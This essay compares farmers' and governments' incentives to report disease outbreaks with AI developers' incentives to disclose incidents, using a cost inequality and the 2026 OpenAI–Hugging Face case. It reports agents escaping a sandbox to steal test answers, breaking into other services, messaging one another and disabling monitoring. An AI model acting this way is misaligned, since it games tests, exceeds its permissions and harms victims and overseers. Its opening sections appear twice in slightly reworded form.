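# Lessons from disease and pest reporting for AI incident disclosure

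## Why would a farmer, a government or an AI developer keep an early problem quiet?

In disease and pest reporting, farmers, vets, growers and doctors tell public authorities about an outbreak, and governments then tell one another. The system relies on lists of notifiable diseases and pests, which the law requires people to report when they find or suspect them. In the United Kingdom, according to *Animal disease surveillance* by the British Veterinary Association (BVA), even someone who only thinks an animal might be affected must report it. Governments report animal disease to the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), and public-health emergencies to the World Health Organization under a treaty called the International Health Regulations (IHR).

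AI incident disclosure is much newer than disease and pest reporting. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its operator set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The legal duties fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) summarises the main American rule, California's SB 53 of 2025, which gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union also has a rule for serious incidents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such duties as uneven across jurisdictions and says incident reporting should cover near misses.

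### Who knows first, and who pays for telling

The first person to notice a problem usually has something to lose by reporting it. With avian influenza, that person is the poultry farmer, who sees birds dying or eating less. *To report or not to report* (Elbers, Gorgievski-Duijvesteijn and colleagues, 2010) describes the thresholds that the Dutch government wrote into law after an epidemic in 2003. A farmer must report if, for example, 0.5% of laying hens die each day for two days running, or if feed or water intake drops by 5% a day over the same period. Only someone who is in the barn every day can know that. Growers and nursery workers tend to be the first to see a plant pest, and a national veterinary service has its laboratory's result before any trading partner does.

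A frontier developer is in an even stronger position to keep a problem quiet, because it owns the logs. As Lemieux and Abouzeid put it, the organisation that runs an AI agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing. Outsiders sometimes detect an incident themselves. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test in July 2026, both companies' security teams found the activity on their own systems, according to OpenAI. But nobody outside the developer sees an event that stays inside its test environment, so a regulator who wants to know about it has to ask. California alleges that OpenAI, when asked, refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

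Early reports are very valuable, but mostly to people other than the reporter. In *Simulation of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Spread and Effects of Mitigation Strategies*, Conrady, Mortensen and colleagues (2023) ran thousands of simulated Danish epidemics in which the first infected farm was detected on day 21, then tested earlier and later detection. For outbreaks starting in large dairy or pig herds, detection a week earlier cut the number of infected farms by 79% on average and the economic losses by 42%. Detection a week later raised infected farms by 929% and losses by 400%. When the disease began in sheep or goats, the week made no significant difference. These results come from a model, and Denmark has had no foot-and-mouth disease since 1983, but one would expect a week's delay to change the outcome more than a week's head start for anything that spreads by contact, because each undetected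 day adds more infections than the day before.

The farmer who reports gets little of that benefit. In the Netherlands, officials may isolate the farm until test results arrive, normally within 48 hours, and at the time of the study by Elbers and colleagues nobody compensated the farmer for losses during that time. Officials parked outside and walked in wearing white protective suits and carrying red cases, so the village soon knew. Farmers accused one another of delaying reports for a few days to get important deliveries out first, and several admitted to having sent suspect animals to slaughter. Of the 33 who answered a questionnaire, 47% expected a false alarm to hurt the farm financially and 44% expected it to hurt the farm's image. Those 33 were under 5% of the farmers' union, so the percentages are rough, but they are consistent with the interviews. Australian farmers in focus groups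 run by BehaviourWorks Australia's *On-farm surveillance and reporting of animals with suspicious symptoms* project also mentioned shame, vets' bills and not knowing what would happen after a report. American farmers call not reporting "shoot, shovel and shut up", a phrase quoted in Hennessy (2016), *Culling and Indemnities in Management of Infectious Animal Disease*.

A government that reports an outbreak risks losing trade. In *Identifying barriers to notification of terrestrial and aquatic animal diseases in Asia-Pacific*, Ernst (2025) surveyed 82 officials who handle notifications to WOAH, and half named reduced access to international markets as the single greatest risk of notifying. The Danish simulations support their concern, with trade losses averaging more than 97% of the total cost. *The Epidemiological and Economic Impact of a Potential Foot-and-Mouth Disease Outbreak*, a similar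 exercise for Austria, puts export losses at 87 to 90%.

Reporting a problem can hurt a frontier developer in three ways. It can set off lawsuits, fines and investigations, and give plaintiffs evidence. It can help rivals, who may learn something useful or win customers while the developer is explaining the problem. It can also reduce the confidence of customers, investors and the public. The industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, has raised much the same concerns. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The Forum speaks for the companies that would face these harms, and it was writing more about voluntary exchange than about legally required reports. However, a source outside the industry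 supports the point about legal risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how, in cyber insurance, firms suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and sees no reason why AI should be different.

### Five instruments, and the problem they do not touch

Animal-health, plant-health and public-health systems have developed several ways to get reports from people who would rather not make them. An indemnity is public or pooled money paid to a reporter for losses the report causes. A reporting clock sets how long a reporter has to file and which event starts the count. A safe harbor shields a reporter from specified legal consequences if the report meets certain conditions. A protected channel lets an employee or an outsider report without retaliation. A concealment penalty punishes hiding, delaying or falsifying a report, separately from any sanction for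 the event itself.

All five mainly affect people's willingness to report a problem, and do much less for someone who has not noticed one. Failing to detect a problem and failing to disclose it look identical from outside because no report arrives in either case, and past outbreaks have involved both. Foot-and-mouth outbreaks between 1992 and 2003 in countries normally free of the disease took 7 to 24 days to come to light, according to a review cited in *A Meta-Population Model of Potential Foot-and-Mouth Disease Transmission, Clinical Manifestation, and Detection*. The causes included misdiagnosis, mild symptoms and slow laboratories, as well as deliberate under-reporting by farmers. Many Dutch poultry farmers suspect avian influenza only when deaths are rising exponentially, so they miss milder strains in good faith.

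Ernst's survey suggests that unwillingness explains less of governments' silence than one might think, though I would be cautious about relying on it heavily. Officials most often named diagnosis and laboratory confirmation as what would most likely prevent or delay a notification. Their organisations' capability and knowledge together explained 37% of the variation in how firmly they intended to notify, while the risk they saw in notifying had no significant correlation with that intention.

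## Why would a farmer, a government or an AI developer keep an early problem quiet?

In disease and pest reporting, farmers, vets, growers and doctors tell public authorities about outbreaks, and governments then tell one another. It relies on lists of notifiable diseases and pests, which the law requires people to report when they find or suspect them. In the United Kingdom, the duty applies even to someone who only thinks an animal might be affected, according to *Animal disease surveillance* by the British Veterinary Association (BVA). Governments report animal disease to the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), and public-health emergencies to the World Health Organization under a treaty called the International Health Regulations (IHR).

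AI incident disclosure is much newer. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set, and a near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The legal duties to report fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's 2025 law SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026, *Deviant Machines*). The European Union has its own rule for serious incidents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such duties as uneven across jurisdictions and includes near misses in incident reporting.

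### Who knows first, and who pays for telling

The first person to notice a problem usually has something to lose. With avian influenza, that person is the poultry farmer, who sees birds dying or eating less. *To report or not to report* (Elbers, Gorgievski-Duijvesteijn and colleagues, 2010) describes the reporting thresholds that the Dutch government wrote into its regulations after an epidemic in 2003. A farmer must report if, for example, 0.5% of laying hens die each day for two days running, or if feed or water intake drops by 5% a day over the same period. Only someone who walks through the barn every day can spot these changes. Growers and nursery workers tend to be the first to see a plant pest, and a national veterinary service has its laboratory's result before any trading partner does.

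A frontier developer is in an even stronger position to keep a problem quiet, because it owns the logs. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the organisation that runs an AI agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing. Outsiders can sometimes detect an incident themselves. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test in July 2026, and OpenAI says each company's security team found the activity on its own side. But no outsider sees an event that stays inside a developer's test environment, so a regulator has to ask the developer about it. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California alleges OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

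Early reports are very valuable, but mostly to people other than the reporter. In *Simulation of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Spread and Effects of Mitigation Strategies*, Conrady, Mortensen and colleagues (2023) simulated thousands of Danish epidemics in which the first infected farm was detected on day 21, then varied the detection date. For outbreaks starting in large dairy or pig herds, detection a week earlier cut the number of infected farms by 79% on average and the economic losses by 42%. Detection a week later raised infected farms by 929% and losses by 400%. For outbreaks starting in sheep or goats, the week made no significant difference. These figures come from a model, and Denmark has had no foot-and-mouth disease since 1983, but for anything that spreads by contact, one would expect a delay to add more cases than equally earlier detection prevents.

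The farmer who reports gets little of that benefit. In the Netherlands, officials could isolate the farm until test results arrived, normally within 48 hours, and at the time of the study by Elbers and colleagues nobody compensated the farmer for losses during the wait. Officials parked outside and walked in wearing white protective suits and carrying red cases, so the village soon knew. Farmers accused one another of waiting a few days to get important deliveries out first, and several admitted sending suspect animals to slaughter. Of the 33 who answered a questionnaire, 47% expected a false alarm to hurt the farm financially and 44% expected it to hurt the farm's image. Those 33 were under 5% of the farmers' union, so the percentages are rough, though farmers said similar things in interviews. In focus groups for BehaviourWorks Australia's *On-farm surveillance and reporting of animals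 with suspicious symptoms*, Australian farmers also mentioned shame, vets' bills and not knowing what would happen after a report. *Culling and Indemnities in Management of Infectious Animal Disease* (Hennessy, 2016) quotes the well-worn phrase "shoot, shovel and shut up" for the alternative to reporting.

A government that reports an outbreak risks losing trade. In *Identifying barriers to notification of terrestrial and aquatic animal diseases in Asia-Pacific*, Ernst (2025) surveyed 82 officials with a role in notifying WOAH, and half of them named reduced access to international markets as the greatest risk. Simulations support this concern. Trade losses made up more than 97% of the total cost on average in the Danish simulations, and *The Epidemiological and Economic Impact of a Potential Foot-and-Mouth Disease Outbreak*, a similar study for Austria, puts export losses at 87 to 90%.

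Reporting an incident can harm a frontier developer legally, competitively and reputationally. The report may set off lawsuits, fines and investigations, and give plaintiffs evidence. Rivals may learn something useful from it, or win customers while the developer is explaining the incident. Customers, investors and the public may lose confidence in the developer. The industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, has similar concerns. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing loses its value quickly once participants fear regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The Forum speaks for the companies that would suffer these harms, and its warning concerns voluntary exchange more than legally required reports. Some separate evidence for the legal concern comes from cyber insurance, where,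 according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and AI is unlikely to be an exception.

### Five instruments, and a problem they barely touch

Animal-health, plant-health and public-health systems have developed several ways to get reports from people who would rather not make them. An indemnity compensates a reporter, from public or pooled money, for losses that result from the report. A reporting clock sets how long a reporter has to report and which event starts the countdown. A safe harbor protects a reporter from specified legal consequences if the report meets set conditions. A protected channel lets an employee or an outsider report without retaliation. A concealment penalty punishes hiding, delaying or falsifying a report, separately from any sanction for the event itself.

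All five mainly affect willingness to report, and do much less for someone who has not noticed a problem. Undetected and undisclosed problems look the same from outside because neither produces a report, and real outbreaks often involve both. A review cited in *A Meta-Population Model of Potential Foot-and-Mouth Disease Transmission, Clinical Manifestation, and Detection* found that foot-and-mouth outbreaks between 1992 and 2003 in countries normally free of the disease took 7 to 24 days to come to light. The causes included misdiagnosis, mild symptoms, slow laboratories and deliberate under-reporting by farmers. Many Dutch poultry farmers think of avian influenza only when deaths are rising exponentially, so they can miss milder strains in good faith.

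Unwillingness may explain less of governments' silence than the trade figures suggest. The officials Ernst surveyed most often named diagnosis and laboratory confirmation as likely to delay a notification. Their organisations' capability and knowledge together explained 37% of the variation in how firmly they intended to notify, while the risk they saw in notifying had no significant correlation with that intention. These results should be discounted somewhat, because the officials were describing their own intention to do their duty. After diagnosis and confirmation, the most common obstacles were administrative, including waiting for approval from senior officials or ministers, so the survey would count a minister's deliberate delay to protect exports as an administrative one.

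Frontier developers sometimes miss early problems and sometimes fail to escalate the ones they notice. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two cases it later reported, and Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of the four incidents it eventually disclosed, as Lemieux and Abouzeid note. OpenAI also saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach but did not escalate them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

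The difference between concealing a problem and not knowing about it matters for enforcement. Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, modelled a regulator who audits companies for unreported security breaches. In their model, an audit cannot distinguish concealment from ignorance. If that holds for AI, a heavy penalty for concealment gives a developer a reason to monitor less, because it cannot hide what its monitors never recorded.

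### The decision as an inequality

Suppose, then, that the developer does know. A short inequality captures its choice. The developer reports if

L + M − B < p(D + F)

The left side is the cost of reporting. L is the legal cost, M is the market cost, both competitive and reputational (customers, investors, rivals), and B is any payment the developer receives for reporting. The right side is the expected cost of hiding the event, where p is the chance that it comes out anyway, D is what it costs the developer if others expose it, and F is the penalty for concealment. *A Model of Producer Incentives for Livestock Disease Management* (Ranjan and Lubowski, 2004) is an earlier version of this idea from livestock economics. It describes a producer who knows more than the government about which animals are at risk, and who weighs a reward for reporting against the fall in prices once the disease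 becomes public.

In this invented example, L is 120, M is 80, B is 0, D is 300 and F is 1, all in millions of dollars, and p is 0.2. Reporting costs 200 and hiding costs 0.2 × (300 + 1), or 60.2, so the developer hides the problem. The table changes one term at a time.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 60.2 | Hide |
| L falls to 0 | 80 | 60.2 | Hide |
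| M falls to 0 | 120 | 60.2 | Hide |
| p rises to 0.67 | 200 | 201.7 | Report |
| F rises just past 700 | 200 | just over 200 | Report |
| B rises to 140 | 60 | 60.2 | Report |

Neither complete legal immunity nor the absence of any market penalty would make disclosure worthwhile in this case. The changes that would work are hard to imagine in practice: the chance of exposure would have to more than triple, the penalty would have to grow seven-hundredfold, or someone would have to pay a large technology company $140 million for disclosing the problem. A payment that large would also encourage moral hazard, where a company takes less care because someone else will bear part of the loss.

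Much smaller changes are enough when two are combined. With L gone, it is enough either to set a penalty just over 100, instead of 700, or to raise p from 0.2 to 0.27. Because p multiplies D, F and the penalty, all three count for little when p is low. If p is only 0.02, as it might be for an event that never left a test environment, the penalty alone would have to reach 9,700. A protected channel acts directly on p, since every employee who can safely speak raises it. None of the five instruments acts directly on M, although an authority that keeps a report confidential may shrink it.

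These results depend on the figures chosen. If D is raised to 1,000, the developer fears exposure enough to report without any new policy. Nobody has measured p for AI incidents. The closest figure from animal health, which Ernst cites from earlier work, is that 12 to 22% of immediate notifications to WOAH between 2005 and 2009 resulted from WOAH searching for unofficial reports and asking the government concerned about them. That percentage is not p, because it leaves out outbreaks that nobody found.

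### What the inequality leaves out

People sometimes report even when it doesn't benefit them, out of conscience or respect for the law, and the formula leaves out both motives. Half of the Dutch farmers who answered the questionnaire would still consider a report useful if it turned out to be a false alarm, and 41% said the legal duty was their most important reason for reporting.

A reputation for candour can turn part of the loss from reporting into a gain. When Ernst's respondents were asked for the greatest single benefit of notifying, 46% chose their country's reputation for transparency and compliance, while 33% chose limiting the spread of disease. The survey doesn't show whether customers and investors would reward an AI company in the same way.

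The inequality describes one decision, but a farm or a developer deals with the same regulator for years. That can encourage honesty if the regulator is more lenient with a company that has been honest before. It can also discourage honesty. Hennessy argues that when costs carry over into later periods, a payment that covers only current losses will not be enough to prompt a report.

The formula also treats the developer as a single decision-maker, but an engineer may want to report while a lawyer advises against it and an executive has a product launch in three weeks. A similar conflict can arise on a smaller scale in Dutch poultry farming, where a vet who reports over a client's objection may lose the client. Among vets, 72% felt that the decision to report was entirely their own, compared with 33% of farmers.

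The largest omission from the farmer's calculation is harm to everyone else. In the Danish simulation, waiting an extra week to report leaves roughly ten times as many farms infected, but the first farmer doesn't count those farms' losses unless a court or a penalty forces him to.

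## What has happened to AI developers that disclosed incidents?

A developer that finds an incident today can look at what happened to others that disclosed incidents before deciding whether to report it. OpenAI is the main example. In July 2026 it announced that its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI in November. Anthropic, another frontier developer, disclosed smaller incidents in October. A lawyer estimating the legal cost of reporting (L in the inequality above) has little evidence beyond these two companies.

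### How the Hugging Face break-in became public

The break-in happened between July 11 and July 13, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test was supposed to run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet. The models escaped the sandbox, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

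Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on July 16, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had already notified law enforcement but did not know whose system it was or which model it ran on.

OpenAI later published a day-by-day account in a technical report. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face, only as a customer worried about its data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that one of OpenAI's server names had appeared in its own investigation. OpenAI made its announcement on July 21.

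California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it days later. In the July 21 announcement, however, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI says it noticed on its own that agents were misbehaving on its systems, but confirmed where else they had been by comparing findings with Hugging Face.

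OpenAI's quick announcement is weak evidence of what it would do if nobody outside knew about an incident. By July 20, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident, law enforcement had a report, and Hugging Face's investigators had a server name that pointed to OpenAI. The chance of exposure, p, was close to 1, and a developer in that position gains almost nothing by hiding the incident.

The law played a smaller part. SB 53 did not cover the incident, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raised the possibility that Europe's reporting rules do not cover the prototype that carried out most of the breach.

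### Disclosure in instalments

The early reception was fairly kind. On the day of the announcement, The Record reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was not yet clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

Within days, though, AI executives were demanding details, Fortune (2026) reported on July 24. It also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before because the company was still investigating. Delangue called for openness too, and his proposals included releasing the details of the hack for the industry to study and $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

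On July 28, OpenAI updated its announcement to say that its agents had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, using credentials already exposed online, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. A day later, it said that METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study the behaviour of AI models, would assess what the agents had done. Their report and OpenAI's own came out on August 26.

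The technical report contained the most damaging facts so far, and OpenAI had supplied them itself. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, and responders found agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

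OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. If that is right, the problem in the weeks before the break-in was more a failure to recognize and escalate the signals than a decision to hide anything.

OpenAI reported the flaw in its server software to the software's maker on July 6, one day after its responders found the compromise. This followed software companies' settled practice for telling one another about flaws. They had no comparable practice for disclosing that a developer's own agents had found and used a flaw, and the public learned seven weeks later that OpenAI's agents had done so.

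The report did not satisfy everyone. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered both what OpenAI had disclosed and what it still had not.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

A developer that discloses an incident should expect others to retell it less carefully. In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that wanted more transparency from OpenAI (City & State PA, 2026). The attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the prototype was for internal research and was never meant for release.

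California opened an investigation into OpenAI around the start of September. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, Attorney General Bonta was one of the officials who had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring the year before, under a binding agreement that included security commitments from the company. He said his office had been involved with the incident since the start.

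California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable models at the time. It had announced the pause on September 25, and the pause ended on October 1. The state was unhappy with OpenAI's response to the subpoena. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

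He filed that complaint on November 16, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. In it, he accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public about its testing, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the public. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

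The size of the penalties would depend on how a court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 events were one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each misleading statement to each user would give a far higher total. For a frontier developer, the court order may be a more serious threat than the penalties, because it could change how the company is allowed to train and test its models.

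Bonta justified the suit partly by pointing to costs to others. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. The first farmer ignores the same kind of costs when he delays a report.

### Where California got its facts

Much of the complaint restates things OpenAI had already published or had told the state. The table traces some of the main allegations.

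| California's allegation | Where the underlying fact appeared |
|---|---|
| OpenAI removed protections from models during testing | OpenAI's announcement of July 21 |
| OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack | OpenAI's technical report of August 26 |
| Agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems | The technical report describes an episode of this kind on July 19 |
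| Agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | A report by OpenAI in early October |
| More capable models are harder to supervise | A research report by OpenAI in November |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office |
| OpenAI did not run the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy called for | The policy is OpenAI's; the comparison is the state's |
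| OpenAI refused to give details of all known incidents | The attorney general's own dealings with OpenAI |

According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta cited the two reports from October and November against the company. Neither was about the break-in. One described a weakness that OpenAI had found in its own monitoring, and the other was safety research. Outside researchers want developers to publish this kind of work, so these two citations are perhaps the most discouraging for other developers.

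The accusation of deception makes this worse. To support it, the state has to show that what happened differed from what OpenAI promised about its testing, and OpenAI's own disclosures are a large part of the evidence it can use. An honest account of an incident can therefore become evidence that earlier assurances were false. A developer might respond by disclosing less or by promising less in the first place, and neither would help the public.

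California's complaint against OpenAI also faults the company for withholding information, so the state did not sue it simply for being open. The complaint's wording does not make clear whether California is punishing the incident or the concealment. OpenAI's silence also hurt the company, but only because a regulator knew enough to ask.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In the statement quoted by Smalley, a spokesperson said that since July the company had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent report, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for finding and disclosing further cases. The spokesperson also said the company had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office.

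The claim that other labs have the same problem is plausible, and Anthropic's disclosures offer some support for it, but it does not fully answer California's complaint. California alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and misled people about its precautions. A company could do both even if its competitors had the same technical problem.

An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI is worse than its rivals. The figure of more than 80 depends on how many tests OpenAI ran, how closely it watched them and what it counted as a loss of control. A developer that searched its records less thoroughly would find fewer incidents and look safer. No other developer has published a comparable count. Bonta nonetheless used the figure prominently, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California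 sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Other AI developers may soon be in OpenAI's position. Bonta said in September that he was watching whether the wider industry complies with state law, including consumer protection and data security rules.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the federal inquiry

Anthropic's October disclosures involved less dramatic events, but these also reached real institutions. They included 20 incomplete visa applications filed on a live government website and a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. The tip was sent in July and discovered in late September, and notification followed in early October.

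Most of the delay therefore came before detection. Between eight and twelve weeks passed before anyone identified the false tip, and the notification followed within about two weeks. The Hugging Face case was similar, though shorter. Agents were on the internet from July 8, the alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, and the announcement followed two days later. A rule requiring faster reporting after detection would have done little to shorten either delay.

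A false tip can send police after an innocent person or take them away from real work, and a correction two months later cannot undo what they have already done. A report to a regulator would not have solved this by itself, because the police needed the information more urgently than any AI authority did. Disease reporting similarly has to inform both the veterinary service, so it can act, and neighbouring farms, so they can protect themselves.

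The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has also sent demands to several AI developers. Such an inquiry may discourage disclosure less than a lawsuit against one company, because when the regulator questions developers across the industry, a developer cannot count on avoiding scrutiny by keeping quiet.

### Who found the incidents, and which ones are missing

Hugging Face detected and announced the break-in to its systems, and OpenAI then identified itself as the source. OpenAI's own staff and monitoring tools detected the warning signs of May and June, but the public heard about them only in August, in a report that the break-in had made necessary.

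Other cases came out through a mixture of sources. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier incidents from the complaint at RubyGems (a repository of software packages), a German site called DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation. It adds that agents took data from Australian government websites. The state says both OpenAI and third parties identified such attacks after July, but doesn't specify in its summary who found which. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state says that in some of these cases the agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

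On July 28, OpenAI knew of "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. By November, it had warned dozens of organisations. The two counts may not measure the same thing, and it would be unfair to treat the first as a lie, since OpenAI gave it before finishing its review. Still, the difference suggests that an early report of an AI incident is likely to understate the incident's extent. If regulators treat every correction as proof of deception, developers will delay their warnings until they are certain.

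Independent evaluators played a smaller role. METR and Redwood Research gave readers an account that OpenAI had not written, but they did not discover the break-in.

The known record contains far more events with an outside victim than events that stayed inside a developer's systems. Even the figure of more than 80 losses of control became public only through the state's lawsuit, and press accounts name only a handful of them. A developer that detected an incident and decided to say nothing would not appear in the record, so the short gap between detection and disclosure in the known cases may not be typical.

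### Did disclosure bring on the lawsuit?

The break-in would probably have led to an investigation even if OpenAI had not disclosed it, although the letter from the states, the investigation, the subpoena and the suit all came after the disclosure, which suggests a link. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI disclosed anything, and it had evidence that pointed to OpenAI's systems. If OpenAI had kept quiet and Hugging Face had then named it, California would have had a cover-up to investigate as well as the attack.

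OpenAI also faced lawsuits unrelated to the break-in. Florida's attorney general sued it in June, a month before the incident, over the alleged dangers of its product. By November, at least eight states were suing it over ChatGPT's alleged effects on children and vulnerable adults. A smaller developer with no such history might have received a milder response to the same announcement, or might have had more trouble withstanding even a mild one.

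To isolate the effect of disclosure, we would need to compare how regulators treated a developer that disclosed an incident with how they treated one that hid a similar incident that later came out. The AI record has no clear pair like this. It is easier to see how disclosure affected the content of California's case than whether the state would have brought the case without it. Without the August report, the state would have had to discover the May and June warnings through its subpoena, which by its own account produced very little. The state would also have had less to say about OpenAI's ability to supervise its models without the October and November publications.

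This gives a developer's lawyers a reason to recommend a short announcement and no technical report, particularly when a victim has already made the basic facts public. OpenAI disclosed more than that, but some of its conduct was still consistent with legal caution. It had outside lawyers working on the response, and it describes the security firm CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist the lawyers. In American litigation, that arrangement can help keep investigators' findings from an opponent, although OpenAI does not give this as its reason.

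Failing to report an incident also carries legal risk. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. That case concerns a user's actions, while the California case concerns those of OpenAI's own agents. Still, it means that a developer's lawyers now have to weigh the risk of a lawsuit for not reporting against the risk of one that quotes the company's published reports.

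## Does paying for losses bring reports in, and what could be paid for in AI?

A developer that reports an incident bears the legal bills and lost business itself. An American poultry farmer who reports avian influenza bears less of the loss, because the federal government pays for the flock it destroys. That payment is the term B in the reporting inequality.

### What the money covers

The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), runs the scheme, and taxpayers fund it. Once officials identify the virus in a flock, they count the living birds and the eggs and multiply each count by a standard value. A farmer who thinks the value is too low has 15 days to appeal and can bring in an independent appraiser. APHIS also pays for killing and disposal, for contaminated feed that can't be cleaned, and for disinfecting the barns. The money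 for the birds arrives two to three weeks after the paperwork.

The standard values assume healthy birds, although a sick flock is worth very little. They leave out lost income. According to APHIS's *HPAI Response Poultry Indemnity Valuation* (2023), the payments are meant to encourage prompt reporting and investment in disease prevention, not to protect farmers from every consequence of disease. The law also doesn't let the agency pay for production lost while a farm stands empty, according to an APHIS leaflet.

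Farmers are not paid for birds that die of the disease before officials can destroy them. In February 2025, USDA raised the payment for a laying hen to $16.94 (USDA, 2025), so a farm with 100,000 hens loses $16,940 for every 1% of the flock that dies before the count. Because the virus is so lethal, this rule gives farmers a reason to report quickly without officials having to enforce a deadline. A farmer can also lose the whole payment if the farm's biosecurity is poor. Biosecurity means the precautions that keep disease out, such as disinfecting equipment and keeping wild birds away from feed.

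### Hidden care and hidden infection

APHIS wants one payment to serve two purposes, but the standard economic model of livestock indemnities suggests that it can't serve both well. *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection* (Gramig, Horan and Wolf, 2008) models a farmer who knows, when the government doesn't, how much care the farm takes before an outbreak and whether the herd is sick after infection.

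The second problem is the simpler one. A farmer who reports receives a payment, T. One who stays silent may still be caught, with probability p, and then receives T minus a fine, F. If nobody finds out, the farmer sells the animals quietly for S. Leaving aside the farmer's attitude to risk and the effect on later years, reporting pays if

T ≥ p(T − F) + (1 − p)S

which rearranges to

F ≥ (1 − p)(S − T)/p

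Suppose a farmer would receive 40 for reporting an infection and 50 from a quiet sale, and officials find one hidden infection in ten. The fine for hiding an infection must then be at least 0.9 × 10/0.1, or 90, to make reporting worth as much as hiding. If officials find one in five, a fine of 40 is enough. If the payment matches the quiet sale price, no fine is needed.

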